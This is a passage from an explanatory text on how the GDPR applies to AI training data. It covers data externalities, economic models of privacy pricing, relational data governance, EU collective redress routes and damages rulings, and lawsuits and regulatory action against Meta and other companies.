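Marta's share of the data would be larger in a specialised model. The EDPB gives the example of a developer that refines a model with posts from a group of 5,000 people. The average member supplies 0.02 per cent of the additional data, about 150,000 times Marta's share of the large corpus.

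The cost of retraining is unlikely to give Marta the leverage that her data does not. If she could insist on a new model, a developer facing a bill of several million dollars would have good reason to pay her to drop the request. But the CNIL does not expect retraining where it would be disproportionate, and it lets developers combine requests. A developer that retrains periodically pays for the same new model whether or not her request is in the batch.

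## Why one person's choice does not settle what a model can infer

Suppose the forum developer retrains its model without Marta's post. Someone who types her age, town and occupation into the new chatbot may still get a good guess about her politics or income, because the model has learned from millions of other people how these traits are related. This effect of one person's data on what can be learned about others is called a data externality. Marta has no right to remove the posts that made the guess possible, since they are not about her.

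*Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) gives several examples that predate chatbots. Students at MIT showed that they could predict whether a man was gay from the sexuality of his Facebook friends. Geneticists found that DNA tests from 2 per cent of a population would be enough to identify nearly everyone else. Refusing to share data can also reveal something about the person who refuses. When car insurers offer a discount to drivers who install a tracking device, careful drivers are more likely to accept, so the insurer can assume that those who decline are less careful and charge them more.

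### Two people and one platform

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses a platform that wants to estimate a trait of each user, such as a preference or a habit. The paper assumes that traits follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution and may be correlated between people, and that each user's data is a noisy measure of their trait. The platform makes each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer for their data. It earns more as its estimates improve, while users dislike being predicted, some much more than others. The paper measures the loss of privacy as "leaked information", which is how much data reduces the expected squared error of the platform's best estimate.

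The simplest case involves only Marta and her friend Jonas, and the trait is how far left or right each leans politically. Each trait has variance 1, the two traits have correlation r, and each person's data equals their trait plus noise of variance 1. Before either shares data, the platform's expected squared error in estimating Marta's trait is 1.

If only Marta shares, the error falls by 1/2, because half the variation in her data is noise. If only Jonas shares, it falls by r²/2. If Marta then shares too, her data reduces the remaining error, u = 1 − r²/2, by u²/(u + 1). The total reduction is r²/2 + u²/(u + 1) = 2/(4 − r²).

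| Correlation r | Only Marta shares | Only Jonas shares | Both share | What Marta's data adds to Jonas's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.533 | 0.408 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.595 | 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.627 | 0.222 |

If Marta refuses to share her data, the platform can still learn more than half of what it would have learned about her with that data, given a correlation of 0.8.

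### Why the price falls

Marta will sell her data only if the payment at least covers the value she places on the privacy she loses. Suppose she and Jonas each value a unit of privacy at 1.5, while a unit of information about either of them is worth 1 to the platform. They should not sell, because they would lose more than the platform gains. If only Marta sold, her data would reveal 0.5 units of information about her, so she would want at least 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But once Jonas sells, her own data reveals only another 0.275 units about her, so she will accept 1.5 × 0.275 ≈ 0.41. The same is true of Jonas once Marta sells.

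The platform can therefore buy both people's data for 0.83 and obtain information worth 1.19. Marta and Jonas each lose privacy worth 0.89 and receive 0.41, which leaves each of them 0.48 worse off than if nobody had sold. Marta can't avoid this loss by refusing alone, because if Jonas sells, she still loses privacy worth 1.5 × 0.32 = 0.48 and receives no money. At a correlation of 0.9, the platform pays less for both people's data than it would pay for one person's data alone.

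A low price for personal data is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy, although economists and companies have often read it that way. The price may be low only because other people have already given most of the information away.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. Users who value their privacy less than the platform values the information always sell. The market works well if the people who value privacy highly have traits unrelated to anyone else's. If their traits are correlated with those of willing sellers, and they care enough about privacy, users sell too much data, and closing the market can leave society better off. Competition between platforms does not reliably help. A tax tailored to each person could correct the problem, but the tax authority would need to know an enormous amount about everybody. A uniform tax might block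 sales that do more good than harm.

The outcome depends on an assumption about how people coordinate. At a price of 0.41, Marta and Jonas could also both refuse, and neither would then want to sell alone. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets whichever of these outcomes it prefers. An informal agreement to refuse might not last, because the platform could offer Marta slightly more than 0.75, which she would accept whatever Jonas did. Jonas would then settle for 0.41, and the platform would still make a small profit. To hold out reliably, they would need a commitment that neither could break for a better offer.

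Acemoglu and colleagues propose a different solution, in which a trusted mediator alters the data before the platform sees it, removing whatever it reveals about people who have refused to share. The mediator needs the refusers' data to do this, so the people who care most about privacy would have to give their data to another organisation. The method also requires knowing how everyone's traits are correlated, which is much harder to establish for billions of web pages than for a table of numbers.

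The pricing results apply only where a developer has to buy data or obtain consent. A developer that scrapes a forum on the basis of legitimate interests pays its members nothing. But the figures for leaked information apply here too, because they don't depend on price. Since a developer can use everyone's posts by default, Marta usually objects when almost everyone else's data is already in the dataset, which is when her objection makes the least difference to what a model can infer about her.

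### When the data goes to a seller

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, trace the harm to how a buyer uses the information. In their model, consumers are unsure how much a product is worth to them. A data intermediary pays them for their information, shares the pooled results with all of them, and sells the results to a company that sets prices. Consumers can then make better choices, but the company can charge more to those willing to pay more.

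A consumer who already knows exactly what the product is worth to her learns nothing from the pooled data, and she loses 3/8 in the model's units from the company's knowledge of her. The intermediary has to compensate her only for what her own data adds. If other people's data already explains 90 per cent of the variation in what she would pay, the intermediary pays her a tenth of her loss.

In other cases, the externality is beneficial. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of patients who have unrelated needs for a treatment but the same mistaken view of its risks. A patient benefits when the others share their impressions, because comparing them with her own lets her separate the common mistake from her own need. The company learns nothing about her from the other patients, because their needs are unrelated to hers.

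When consumers are similar, the intermediary in this model prefers to collect anonymous data and sell the company information about overall demand. Anonymity protects consumers from personalised prices, but each person's data adds less as more people join, and with enough people the intermediary keeps all the value of the information. Since truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, a company could respect everyone's data protection rights and still owe them almost nothing for what it learned.

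### Why better-informed consent is not enough

Choi and colleagues model a monopoly platform that sells a service and decides what data to collect from its users. Some of that data also reveals things about non-users, who lose some privacy without getting the service. The model assumes that consumers understand all the consequences of agreeing, which excludes the common explanation that people share carelessly because nobody reads privacy policies.

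People decide whether to join a platform by comparing life as a user with life as a non-user. Collecting data that exposes non-users makes staying out less attractive, so the platform can take more from its users before they leave. It therefore collects too much data that reveals other people, too little data that doesn't, and too much data in total.

Choi and colleagues then test a rule that lets a platform collect sensitive data only from people who opt in. If the platform may reward consent with a discount, it can raise its basic price by the same amount, and everyone opts in as before. Banning the discounts works better, but if the externality is strong enough, people may still consent in return for a slightly better service, because refusing protects them little. For data that reveals a lot about others and contributes little to the service, the economists suggest that a complete ban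 on collecting it may be necessary.

They saw the GDPR's limits on bundled consent as a step in the right direction. They also reported that most experts expected legitimate interests to apply so narrowly that companies would usually need consent. That has not happened for AI training, as the Cologne ruling on Meta shows, so even a well-designed consent rule would not cover most of the people in a training dataset.

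### How much do friends give away?

The best-known measurement comes from Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell's *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017), which used about 31 million Twitter posts by 13,905 people. For each of 927 users, the researchers also had the posts of the 15 people that user mentioned most often. They estimated the theoretical upper limit on how often any program could correctly guess the user's next word.

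Such a program could be right about 53 per cent of the time using a user's own earlier posts. It could do as well using only the posts of eight or nine of the user's contacts. The researchers extrapolated to a much larger number of contacts and estimated a limit of 60.8 per cent from the contacts' posts alone and 64.0 per cent with the user's posts added. They concluded that a platform could keep about 95 per cent of its potential predictive accuracy after somebody deleted an account, as long as that person's contacts stayed.

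The 95 per cent figure overstates how much friends reveal. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced each user's real contacts with strangers, or with random posts written at about the same times, the limit on predictability was still 51.2 per cent. Much of the predictability therefore comes from ordinary English and from everyone discussing the same news. Above that baseline, real contacts still account for 9.6 of the 12.8 percentage points that a program could gain, or about three quarters.

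Predicting someone's next word is also different from inferring that she is ill. The researchers identified each user's contacts from that user's own posts, so they did not test what a platform could learn about someone who never joined.

One person's data can reveal something about another even if the two are not friends. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a comparison based on nearly 6,000 active Twitter users. Data from people who had been in the same places as a user, but had no social tie to that user, helped to predict the user's behaviour. These data were generally less useful than data from friends, but combining data from several such people sometimes worked better than using data from a few friends.

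Language models draw similar inferences. A model that guesses Anna Berg's email address may be relying on her colleagues' addresses, and GPT-4o may have guessed the personal features in Staufer and Morehouse's studies in a similar way. If most people with a particular surname speak Polish, a model can guess that a stranger with that surname does too, even if its training dataset doesn't mention her. But success at guessing a language is weak evidence of how well a model could infer an illness or a secret.

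### Adam, Ben and the tattoo

Salomé Viljoen thinks that data law has misunderstood why companies collect data. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) imagines a former gang member, Adam, who regrets his past and posts photographs of his gang tattoos on a website for tattoo enthusiasts. He labels them in the hope of helping to identify other gang members. A company buys the website and uses the photographs to develop recognition software. The police then detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

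Adam shared his pictures willingly and approves of how the company used them, so giving him stronger rights over his data would not help Ben. In another version of the story, the authorities photograph Adam's tattoos while he is in custody. A right to refuse would then probably help both men, because Adam would likely use it. But Ben's protection would still depend entirely on whether Adam wanted to refuse.

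Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company "vertical", and the relation between Adam and everyone who shares his tattoo "horizontal". Data law deals mainly with vertical relations. Viljoen also finds the word "externality" misleading. A factory would get rid of its pollution if it could, whereas companies want Adam's data largely because of what it reveals about people like Ben. This describes machine learning well. A model that could make inferences only about the people in its training dataset would be of little use, so developers work hard to make models generalise to new cases.

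Viljoen therefore concludes that individual rights are "structurally incapable" of representing everyone with an interest in a dataset. Viljoen also argues that the harm goes beyond lost autonomy, because data can create or deepen inequality between groups even when each person in the dataset has agreed to its use. As a remedy, Viljoen proposes democratic control over how organisations collect and use data.

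The GDPR gives Ben more protection than this account suggests. If a private security firm in the EU ran the software on his photograph and recorded him as a "probable gang member", that record would be personal data about him. He could use his rights of access and rectification, and perhaps Article 22 on automated decisions. But he gains these rights only when somebody applies the software to him, and he can use them only if he finds out. He has no say over Adam's photographs or the general link the software has learned between the tattoo and gangs. Viljoen's criticism is therefore more convincing about training than about the later use of a model.

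### The tyranny of the minority

Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, whose 2014 chapter on big data and consent Viljoen cites, called a closely related problem the "tyranny of the minority". If a few people disclose something sensitive along with ordinary facts about themselves, a company can learn how the two are connected. It can then apply the pattern to everyone whose ordinary facts it knows, so the few people who disclose determine what the company can infer about the majority who don't.

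Suppose 20,000 of a supermarket's million customers join a scheme for people with diabetes. The supermarket can compare their purchases with everyone else's to estimate which of the other 980,000 customers also have the disease. The estimates will contain errors, especially if people with diabetes who join the scheme shop differently from those who don't. Someone wrongly marked as diabetic may suffer more than someone marked correctly.

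Even if 9,000 of a forum's 10,000 members objected to training, the other 1,000 might still write enough for a model to learn how people there discuss their health. Barocas and Nissenbaum were writing about people who volunteer information, but a developer that relies on legitimate interests doesn't need the consent of those 1,000 members.

### What a refusal still protects

Marta's refusal still helps her. In the two-person example with a correlation of 0.8, it reduces what the platform learns about her from 0.595 to 0.32. The benefit remains in a large population. If n other people share their data and every pair of traits has correlation r, the general formula in *Too Much Data* implies that their data reduces the platform's error about Marta by nr²/(2 − r + nr).

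With a correlation of 0.5, data from ten people reveals 0.38 and data from a hundred reveals 0.49. The figure can't exceed the correlation, however many people share. Other people's data can reveal what Marta has in common with them, but the rest of the uncertainty remains unless she shares too. Even if everyone else has shared, her own data would still add about 0.17.

Her refusal is almost completely effective for a fact that has no parallel in other people's lives, because the correlation between that fact and other people's data is close to zero. A model can't learn what happened at her parents' bakery from thousands of teenagers' posts about divorce, and no collection of strangers' pictures will show her in that particular hospital bed. Individual rights are therefore much better at preventing a model from exposing a specific fact than at preventing a statistical guess. Relatives are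 the main exception, because a cousin may know the same story and share much of the same DNA.

Some inferences also help people. Bergemann and colleagues mention drivers whose location data informs others about traffic. A model trained on other patients' scans might detect Marta's appendicitis sooner. If an externality is beneficial, people may share too little because they ignore what others would gain. Choi and colleagues find no excessive loss of privacy in that case.

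Whether an inference helps or harms Marta depends on who makes it and why. A doctor and an insurer could make the same accurate prediction about her health with opposite effects. This is a reason to regulate how organisations use models rather than stop models from learning the patterns. Regulating use is difficult with a general-purpose model, because the doctor and the insurer may both use it and its developer may not know what either of them asks.

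### Who should get to decide?

A group can consider the effects that its members ignore when they decide separately, but it has to overrule some members. If tattoo owners voted to keep their photographs out of training, they would overrule Adam, who has an honest reason for sharing his. A vote to share would overrule people who value their privacy more.

Majority voting can repeat the market's mistake. Suppose each person's information is worth 1 to a developer, which offers ten people 0.95 each for it. Nine of them value the privacy they would lose at 0.9, and the tenth values it at 5. The nine vote in favour because each gains 0.05, and the developer makes 0.5. The tenth person loses 4.05, far more than the others gain together, but her vote counts the same as anyone else's however strongly she objects. If any one person could veto the sale, though, a member with a trivial objection could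 block a medical dataset that would help thousands.

Whatever institution a group chooses, somebody must decide who belongs to the group. Members of the tattoo website could vote on whether a company may use their photographs, but Ben has never joined, so he would have no vote on software that could lead to his detention. Including him would require a list of everyone who has the tattoo, and people in Ben's position have good reason not to want anyone to compile one.

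## Suing together

A court can define a group of people without listing their names. In a Dutch lawsuit against the social network X, judges have described one group as everyone who lives in the Netherlands, has used X since June 2021 and appears in certain leaked files. The foundation that brought the case, Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie (SOMI), says the court has appointed it to represent them all (SOMI, 2026). Most of them have probably never heard of the foundation. Whether Marta could benefit from a similar case over AI training, and what she could get from it, depends on which of several legal routes an organisation takes.

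### With a mandate and without one

Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, Marta can give a non-profit organisation a mandate to act for her. The organisation must have public-interest aims and be active in data protection. It can then complain to a supervisory authority on her behalf, take the authority to court, or sue the developer. It can claim compensation for her only if national law allows it. An organisation could collect mandates from 500 members of her forum, but each member would have to hear about the case and sign.

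Under Article 80(2), a member state may let an organisation complain or sue without a mandate from the people affected if it believes that a company has infringed their rights. Compensation is not among the remedies it can seek this way, and recital 142 confirms that an organisation may not be allowed to claim it without a mandate. So the organisation could ask a court to stop the developer from using the forum's posts, but not to make the developer pay the members.

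The European Commission's original proposal, from January 2012, would have given organisations in every member state a narrower right, to complain to a regulator about a personal data breach even if no data subject had complained. The text that governments agreed in June 2015 instead let each state choose whether to allow organisations to act without a mandate, and the final regulation kept that choice. Recital 142 gives no reason for it, but the most likely explanation is that governments disagreed about collective lawsuits in general. In 2013 the Commission had issued only a non-binding recommendation that states introduce such lawsuits in several fields, including data protection. It had also advised states to require each claimant's agreement and to guard against abusive litigation.

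German law let consumer associations sue over unlawful business practices. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case against Meta, that such an association could use these suits to enforce the GDPR without a mandate from the people affected and without naming anyone whose rights Meta had infringed.

### Representative actions for consumers

Directive (EU) 2020/1828 created another route, the representative action, which can be used to enforce the GDPR among other laws. A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, and most governments were late in passing it. Member states had to apply the rules from June 2023, but by early that year only Hungary, Lithuania and the Netherlands had told the Commission they had adopted them.

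Only a "qualified entity", an organisation or public body that a member state has approved, can bring a representative action. *Explaining qualified entity* (Rijo, 2026) counts 88 that, in October 2026, could sue anywhere in the EU, including ten from Croatia, nine from the Netherlands and two from Germany. To qualify for cross-border cases, an organisation must have worked publicly for consumers for at least a year, be non-profit, disclose who funds it and be independent of the companies it might sue.

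A qualified entity can ask for an injunction, an order to stop a practice, without proving that anyone suffered a loss or that the company was careless. It can also ask for redress, such as compensation or a refund. Most countries require each consumer to opt in to a redress claim. A few, including the Netherlands and Portugal, include everyone in the group who does not opt out. People who live outside the country where the case is brought must always opt in.

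| Route | Who has to agree | What the organisation can seek |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 80(1) | Each person signs a mandate | A regulator's decision or a court order, and compensation if national law allows it |
| GDPR, Article 80(2), in states that use it | Nobody | A regulator's decision or a court order, but no compensation |
| Directive 2020/1828, injunction | Nobody | An order to stop a practice |
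| Directive 2020/1828, redress with opt-in | Each consumer registers | Compensation, refunds and similar remedies |
| Directive 2020/1828, redress with opt-out | Nobody who lives in the country, though anyone can leave | The same remedies, if Article 80 of the GDPR permits this for data claims |

The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters in AI cases. A developer that relies on legitimate interests can use the posts of people who do nothing, and in an opt-in country those people also get nothing from a successful lawsuit. There are usually many of them. In a German case about advertisements on Amazon's Prime Video service, 180,306 consumers had registered by January 2026, according to BayObLG's *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026), a judgment of Bavaria's highest civil court. Amazon Prime had about 17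 million subscribers in 2019, so around one in a hundred had registered, even though they paid for the service and could see the advertisements.

The losing side normally pays the costs of the case. Consumers do not have to cover them, so the organisation suing on their behalf takes the risk or finds an investor to share it. German law bars deals that promise the investor more than 10 per cent of what the defendant must pay. The Austrian consumer association VSV is suing Meta in Hamburg with money from the litigation funder Padronus, which will receive 9.5 per cent of the compensation if the case succeeds, according to heise online's *German-Austrian attack on Meta's business model*.

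The directive protects consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession. That should include Marta, who wrote her forum post as a private person. A plumber whose business page is in the same training dataset may not count as a consumer, although the GDPR protects data about both of them.

### What counts as damage

Under Article 82, a person can claim compensation for material damage, such as lost money, and for non-material damage, such as distress. Few people lose money because a model trained on their posts, so claims over AI training will mostly be about non-material damage.

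The leading case is *Österreichische Post*, which the EU Court of Justice decided on 4 May 2023. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic facts about them, much as a model might guess Marta's. One man, upset to learn that it had linked him with a particular party, claimed €1,000. The court held that a claimant must show an infringement of the GDPR, actual damage, and a causal link between the two, so a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. But national courts may not reject a claim because the damage is too slight. They set the amount under their own rules, as long as these do not make compensation excessively difficult to obtain.

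In January 2024 the court added the limit that a purely hypothetical fear of misuse is not damage. In that case, an electronics shop had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person, who returned it within about half an hour, apparently without reading it. Later that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal referred to both rulings in a collective case about cookies (Van der Kooij, 2025, *Ontvankelijkheid bij collectieve schadevergoedingsactie wegens privacyschendingen van internetgebruikers*).

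In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, held that merely losing control over one's data can be damage, even if nobody has misused the data and the person feels no particular anxiety. In the case, unknown people had exploited a Facebook search function to match phone numbers with profiles, and data about some 533 million users later appeared online. The court considered €100 suitable compensation for "mere loss of control", according to *Following BGH ruling on Facebook data leak* (2024) by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv). Three weeks after the ruling, vzbv brought a collective action over the leak, partly to stop people's claims from expiring at the end of the year. In June 2026 a Hamburg court suspended a vzbv case against Meta, apparently this one, according to dpa-AFX's *Hamburger Gericht setzt Verfahren gegen Meta aus* (2026).

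Individual awards vary widely. In October 2026 a Munich court ordered Meta to pay two users €100 each over the leak, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Facebook-Mutter Meta muss je 100 Euro an zwei Nutzer zahlen* (2026). In March a court in Jena ordered Meta to pay €3,000 for tracking someone through its business tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Higher Regional Court of Jena ordered Meta Group to pay EUR 3'000*. Other companies build these tools into their websites and apps. VSV is demanding €5,000 per adult over the same tools, and €10,000 for anyone affected as a minor.

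A court would have trouble valuing Marta's damage. The people in the Facebook leak lost control of their data because strangers could see their phone numbers. Anyone could already read Marta's post about the bakery before the developer copied it, so the developer would argue that she gave up control herself in 2015. She could reply that being readable on an old forum is different from being part of a commercial model, but no high court has said what that difference is worth in damages. She has a better claim for the hospital photo, which shows health data and was never published by her, but both claims fail if the training was lawful.

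### Are the harms similar enough?

In Germany, people can claim compensation in one collective case only if their claims are essentially of the same kind. The Berlin Court of Appeal applied that test on 30 April 2026 to an action against X by a Dutch organisation, apparently SOMI. According to law firm Gibson Dunn's client note, *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026), the organisation alleged that X had tracked users for personalised content and advertising, and that a software error had let others connect accounts with phone numbers or email addresses. The organisation wanted at least €750 for every user in Germany.

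The court dismissed the action as inadmissible, so it never decided whether X owed anybody money. German collective cases of this kind have two stages. In the first, judges decide the common questions and specify how consumers can prove they belong to the group. In the second, an administrator checks those proofs and distributes the money. The administrator cannot assess how badly each person suffered, so the court reasoned that the claims must be similar enough to need no such assessment.

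It found that they were not, because the damage depended on how long a person had lost control of the data, how sensitive the data was, whether anyone had misused it, how distressed the person felt, and whether the same data was already public. A politician who has posted her own phone number loses little when it leaks, while someone hiding from a violent former partner may have to move house. The judges refused to award damages for an "average" user because German law has no such standard. They also rejected setting a minimum for everyone and letting people sue separately for more, because a collective case is meant to avoid separate lawsuits.

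The refusal to set a minimum is the weakest part of this reasoning. The Federal Court of Justice had already suggested a standard sum for loss of control alone, and most people who accepted €100 would never have sued for more. If nobody can claim a small uniform sum collectively, most people will get nothing, because few will hire a lawyer over €100. The Berlin judges are more convincing when they say that users' situations differ and that the administrator cannot tell them apart. When Gibson Dunn wrote about the case in July 2026, the ruling could still be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which had not yet decided a similar case.

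The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 7 October 2025, in a case that SOMI and two other foundations brought against TikTok. It rejected a lower court's finding that users' experiences of TikTok varied too much for a collective claim over distress. CMS's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirms the Netherlands as a key jurisdiction* (2025), also a law firm's analysis, reports that the appeal judges considered a collective case more efficient because the group was large and TikTok's alleged conduct was uniform. If differences between users turn out to matter, the court can divide them into subgroups. Tar (2025), in *TikTok ruling expands path for privacy collective claims in the Netherlands*, reads the ruling as covering both distress and loss of control over data.

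The Amsterdam court accepted that non-material privacy harm can in principle be part of a collective case, but it suspended its assessment of the GDPR claims until the EU Court of Justice rules on a related question about Amazon. For now, the case continues only on other legal grounds. Gibson Dunn calls the two rulings mirror images, but that overstates what the Amsterdam court decided.

The Bavarian judgment on Prime Video, from July 2026, suggests how a German claimant might still pass the similarity test. The court held that claims can be similar even if they depend on individual facts, as long as people can prove those facts in a standardized way, for example with a standard document. It therefore admitted the claim for subscribers who had stayed on the version with advertisements, although they lost on the merits. It rejected the claim for those who had paid €2.99 a month to avoid advertisements,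 because each would have had to prove that Amazon's announcement caused them to pay. Users suing over AI training could likewise claim only for loss of control and prove only that they had a public account on the day training began. But the Berlin court would probably still ask what each of them had posted and how widely it had already spread.

### Claiming for people who never asked

The foundation Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland is suing Amazon on behalf of all the company's account holders in the Netherlands, accusing it of breaching the GDPR. There are about 5 million of them, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Rotterdam court asks preliminary questions on class action against Amazon* (2024). Dutch law makes this an opt-out case, so it includes even account holders who have never heard of the foundation.

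The Rotterdam court has asked the EU Court of Justice whether Article 80 allows that. *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out five questions. The most important is whether the mandate requirement prevents an organisation from claiming damages for people who have not instructed it. The Dutch judges also ask whether it matters that account holders have two chances to leave the case, first when the court appoints a representative and again if the parties settle.

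The wording of the GDPR favours Amazon, because Article 80(2) does not list compensation among the things an organisation can seek without a mandate. The foundation's best argument is that Directive 2020/1828 is more recent, covers the GDPR, and lets member states choose opt-out redress. It would be odd for the EU to include the GDPR in that system but exclude opt-out claims for GDPR damages. But a court could also read the directive, which deals with procedure, as leaving the GDPR's own limits in place. The case was still pending in August 2026.

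If Amazon lost and owed €100 to each account holder, an opt-out case covering all 5 million would cost it €500 million. If people had to register and did so at the same rate as the Prime Video subscribers, about 1 per cent, it would owe €5 million, which is very little for a company of Amazon's size.

Dutch courts are also becoming stricter about who may speak for so many people. The Privacy Collective, another foundation, is suing the software companies Oracle and Salesforce for €10 billion, or at least €500 for each of 10 million Dutch internet users, over the tracking that the 2024 cookies ruling concerned. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal let the case go ahead because a "not insignificant" number of people supported it, judging partly by likes on the foundation's website. The Supreme Court overturned this on 17 July 2026, according to *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness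 and similarity* (2026), a report by the Dutch law firm Houthoff. It held that a foundation needs the support of a sufficiently large share of the group, and that the appeal judges had not checked whether the likes came from people in it. However, the foundation does not need members or registered supporters, and the judges were right to count support from other organisations. A court in The Hague must now reconsider the question.

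This test could be hard to pass in a case about scraped data. A foundation suing a social network can advertise to the network's users, but people whose posts a developer scraped from old forums don't know that they are affected. An organisation could ask the forums' moderators or other privacy groups for their backing. The Supreme Court's ruling would allow a court to take that backing into account.

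A third option is to sell or assign the claim. In a case about the German company sprd.net, a court in Leipzig has asked the EU Court of Justice whether Article 80(1) stops people from transferring their compensation claims to a debt-collection firm, according to Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026). If the Court of Justice allows such transfers, companies could gather thousands of small claims without having to be non-profits.

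Collective claims take years. The current Dutch system for collective damages has existed since January 2020, and CMS found that by December 2025 no privacy case under it had reached the stage where judges decide whether the company broke the law. SOMI's case against X, filed in August 2024, reached that stage in October 2026, when the court admitted it after examining whether SOMI's funders had too much control over the claim.

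### The cases against Meta's training

SOMI was the second organisation to try to stop Meta in court. After the Cologne judges refused to block the training in May 2025, SOMI asked a court in Schleswig for an urgent order on 27 June, a month after the training had begun. On 12 August the court dismissed the request as inadmissible because SOMI had waited more than ten weeks after Meta announced its plans on 14 April, and so could not claim that the matter was urgent.

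Paulina Jo Pesch, a German law professor who followed both cases, finds this unconvincing. Pesch points out in *AI hot mess* that SOMI was challenging training that was already under way, which is legally different from training that a company has announced. Meta's account of its plans had also changed. Its privacy policy of 27 May mentioned data from third parties, which its earlier announcements had not. Meta told the court that it would not use data from partners because this was useless for training, and the judges accepted that the policy merely listed types of data it might process. Pesch is a severe critic of both courts, but organisations do face a practical problem in deciding when to sue. If an organisation sues before training starts, it has to rely on the developer's description of its plans. If it waits to see what the developer does, it may be too late for an urgent order. If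 the developer scrapes data without announcing it, the organisation has no announcement to respond to.

SOMI presented the Schleswig ruling as a partial success, saying it showed that Meta's training had broken the GDPR, according to MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025). Tar (2025), in *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case*, concluded from the court documents that a breach was likely, which Meta denies. Such remarks may help in a later case, but a court that dismisses a request as inadmissible has not decided whether the defendant broke the law.

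SOMI had promised to continue, and in February 2026 it brought a collective action against Meta in Germany. MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reports that SOMI wants damages for users in Germany whose data Meta used for training, and better safeguards for adults and minors. SOMI also accuses Meta of giving its chatbot an addictive design, and relies on the EU's laws on digital markets and digital services as well as the GDPR. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The damages claim will have to pass the similarity test that defeated the action against X two months after SOMI sued Meta. The request for safeguards may fare better because it does not depend on how much each user suffered.

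noyb has threatened more than it has done. In May 2025 it sent Meta a letter demanding that it abandon its training plans and said it was considering a European class action. noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!*, which it published in October 2026, mentions the letter but no lawsuit. noyb is preparing its first collective redress case against CRIF, an Austrian credit agency. It still regards collective redress as its main new method of enforcement, and a credit agency is probably an easier first target, since a bad credit score can cost someone a loan or a phone contract, and that is easier to prove than the harm from a model.

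### What a judgment can order

Courts can stop a company from using data in a particular way. Judges in Cologne barred Snap, the owner of Snapchat, from using people's conversations with its chatbot to target advertising (Rijo, *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*, September 2026). Each breach could cost Snap up to €250,000. An order like this protects every user in Germany, including those who never read the privacy settings. Similarly, an order against training on a forum would protect all 10,000 members at once, which individual objections could not guarantee. But it would have to come early, because a ban on further training leaves an existing model in use. The claimant would then also have to persuade the court to restrict the model itself.

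The order covers only the infringement. In a case that vzbv brought against Meta over the slogan "Facebook is and remains free", Advocate General Laila Medina, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, proposed in November 2026 that a service is not free if users pay with their data. If the court agrees, Meta will have to stop calling Facebook free but can go on collecting the data, according to the reasoning in *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Similarly, if a court banned training because the developer had not told forum members about it, the developer could publish a proper notice and start again.

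A judge can also order a company to do things the law already requires, such as protecting children's data, and these duties may last for years. But a judge cannot write a licence. Suppose the forum's members would accept training in return for a yearly audit, a ban on selling the model to insurers and 2 per cent of the revenue. No article of the GDPR entitles them to those terms, so they cannot ask a court to impose them. Compensation does not work as a fee for future use either, because it pays for damage that has already happened.

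The members could get such terms only if the developer agreed to them in a settlement. A strong lawsuit gives a company a reason to agree, and the Dutch system provides for settlements that cover everyone in the group who does not opt out. But a company that expects to win has little reason to compromise. Two people who attended the Cologne hearing told Pesch that the judges had suggested delaying the training by two or three months, or starting with only one of Meta's platforms. Meta refused both and won the next day.

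## What regulators can do without individual requests

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several global technology companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages. The companies had intended to use material that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, would extract from email and messaging accounts. According to the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), such training is a serious intrusion and does not comply with the GDPR.

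If Jonas had connected an agent to his email, it could have read everything Marta had ever written to him there. She probably would not have known, so she could not have objected. The companies' commitments protect her anyway. In their claim, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas overlook that under the GDPR a public authority also enforces controllers' duties for everyone at once.

### Duties that apply before anyone objects

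The data minimisation principle in Article 5 limits a controller to the personal data it needs for its purpose. It resembles the necessity test for legitimate interests but applies whatever the legal ground, so a company could not avoid it by obtaining consent.

Article 25 requires data protection "by design and by default". A company has to build safeguards into its software from the start, such as a filter that removes names before storage. The company may take cost and available technology into account, which leaves room for argument about how good the filter must be. Article 25 also refers to risks to "natural persons", a wider group than data subjects. The company that developed recognition software from Adam's tattoo photographs should therefore have considered the risks to people like Ben.

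Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The controller must describe its plans, explain why they are necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, the controller must consult the supervisory authority, which normally has eight weeks to give written advice. But the controller itself judges how much risk remains, so an optimistic developer may never have to consult the authority. The GDPR also does not require the controller to publish the assessment.

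### What an authority can order

Article 58 lets a supervisory authority investigate on its own initiative and gives it a range of corrective powers.

| Power | What it could mean for a company that scraped a forum |
|---|---|
| Demand information and access | The company must hand over its impact assessment and let inspectors examine the dataset |
| Issue a warning | The authority tells the company, before training, that its plan is likely to break the law |
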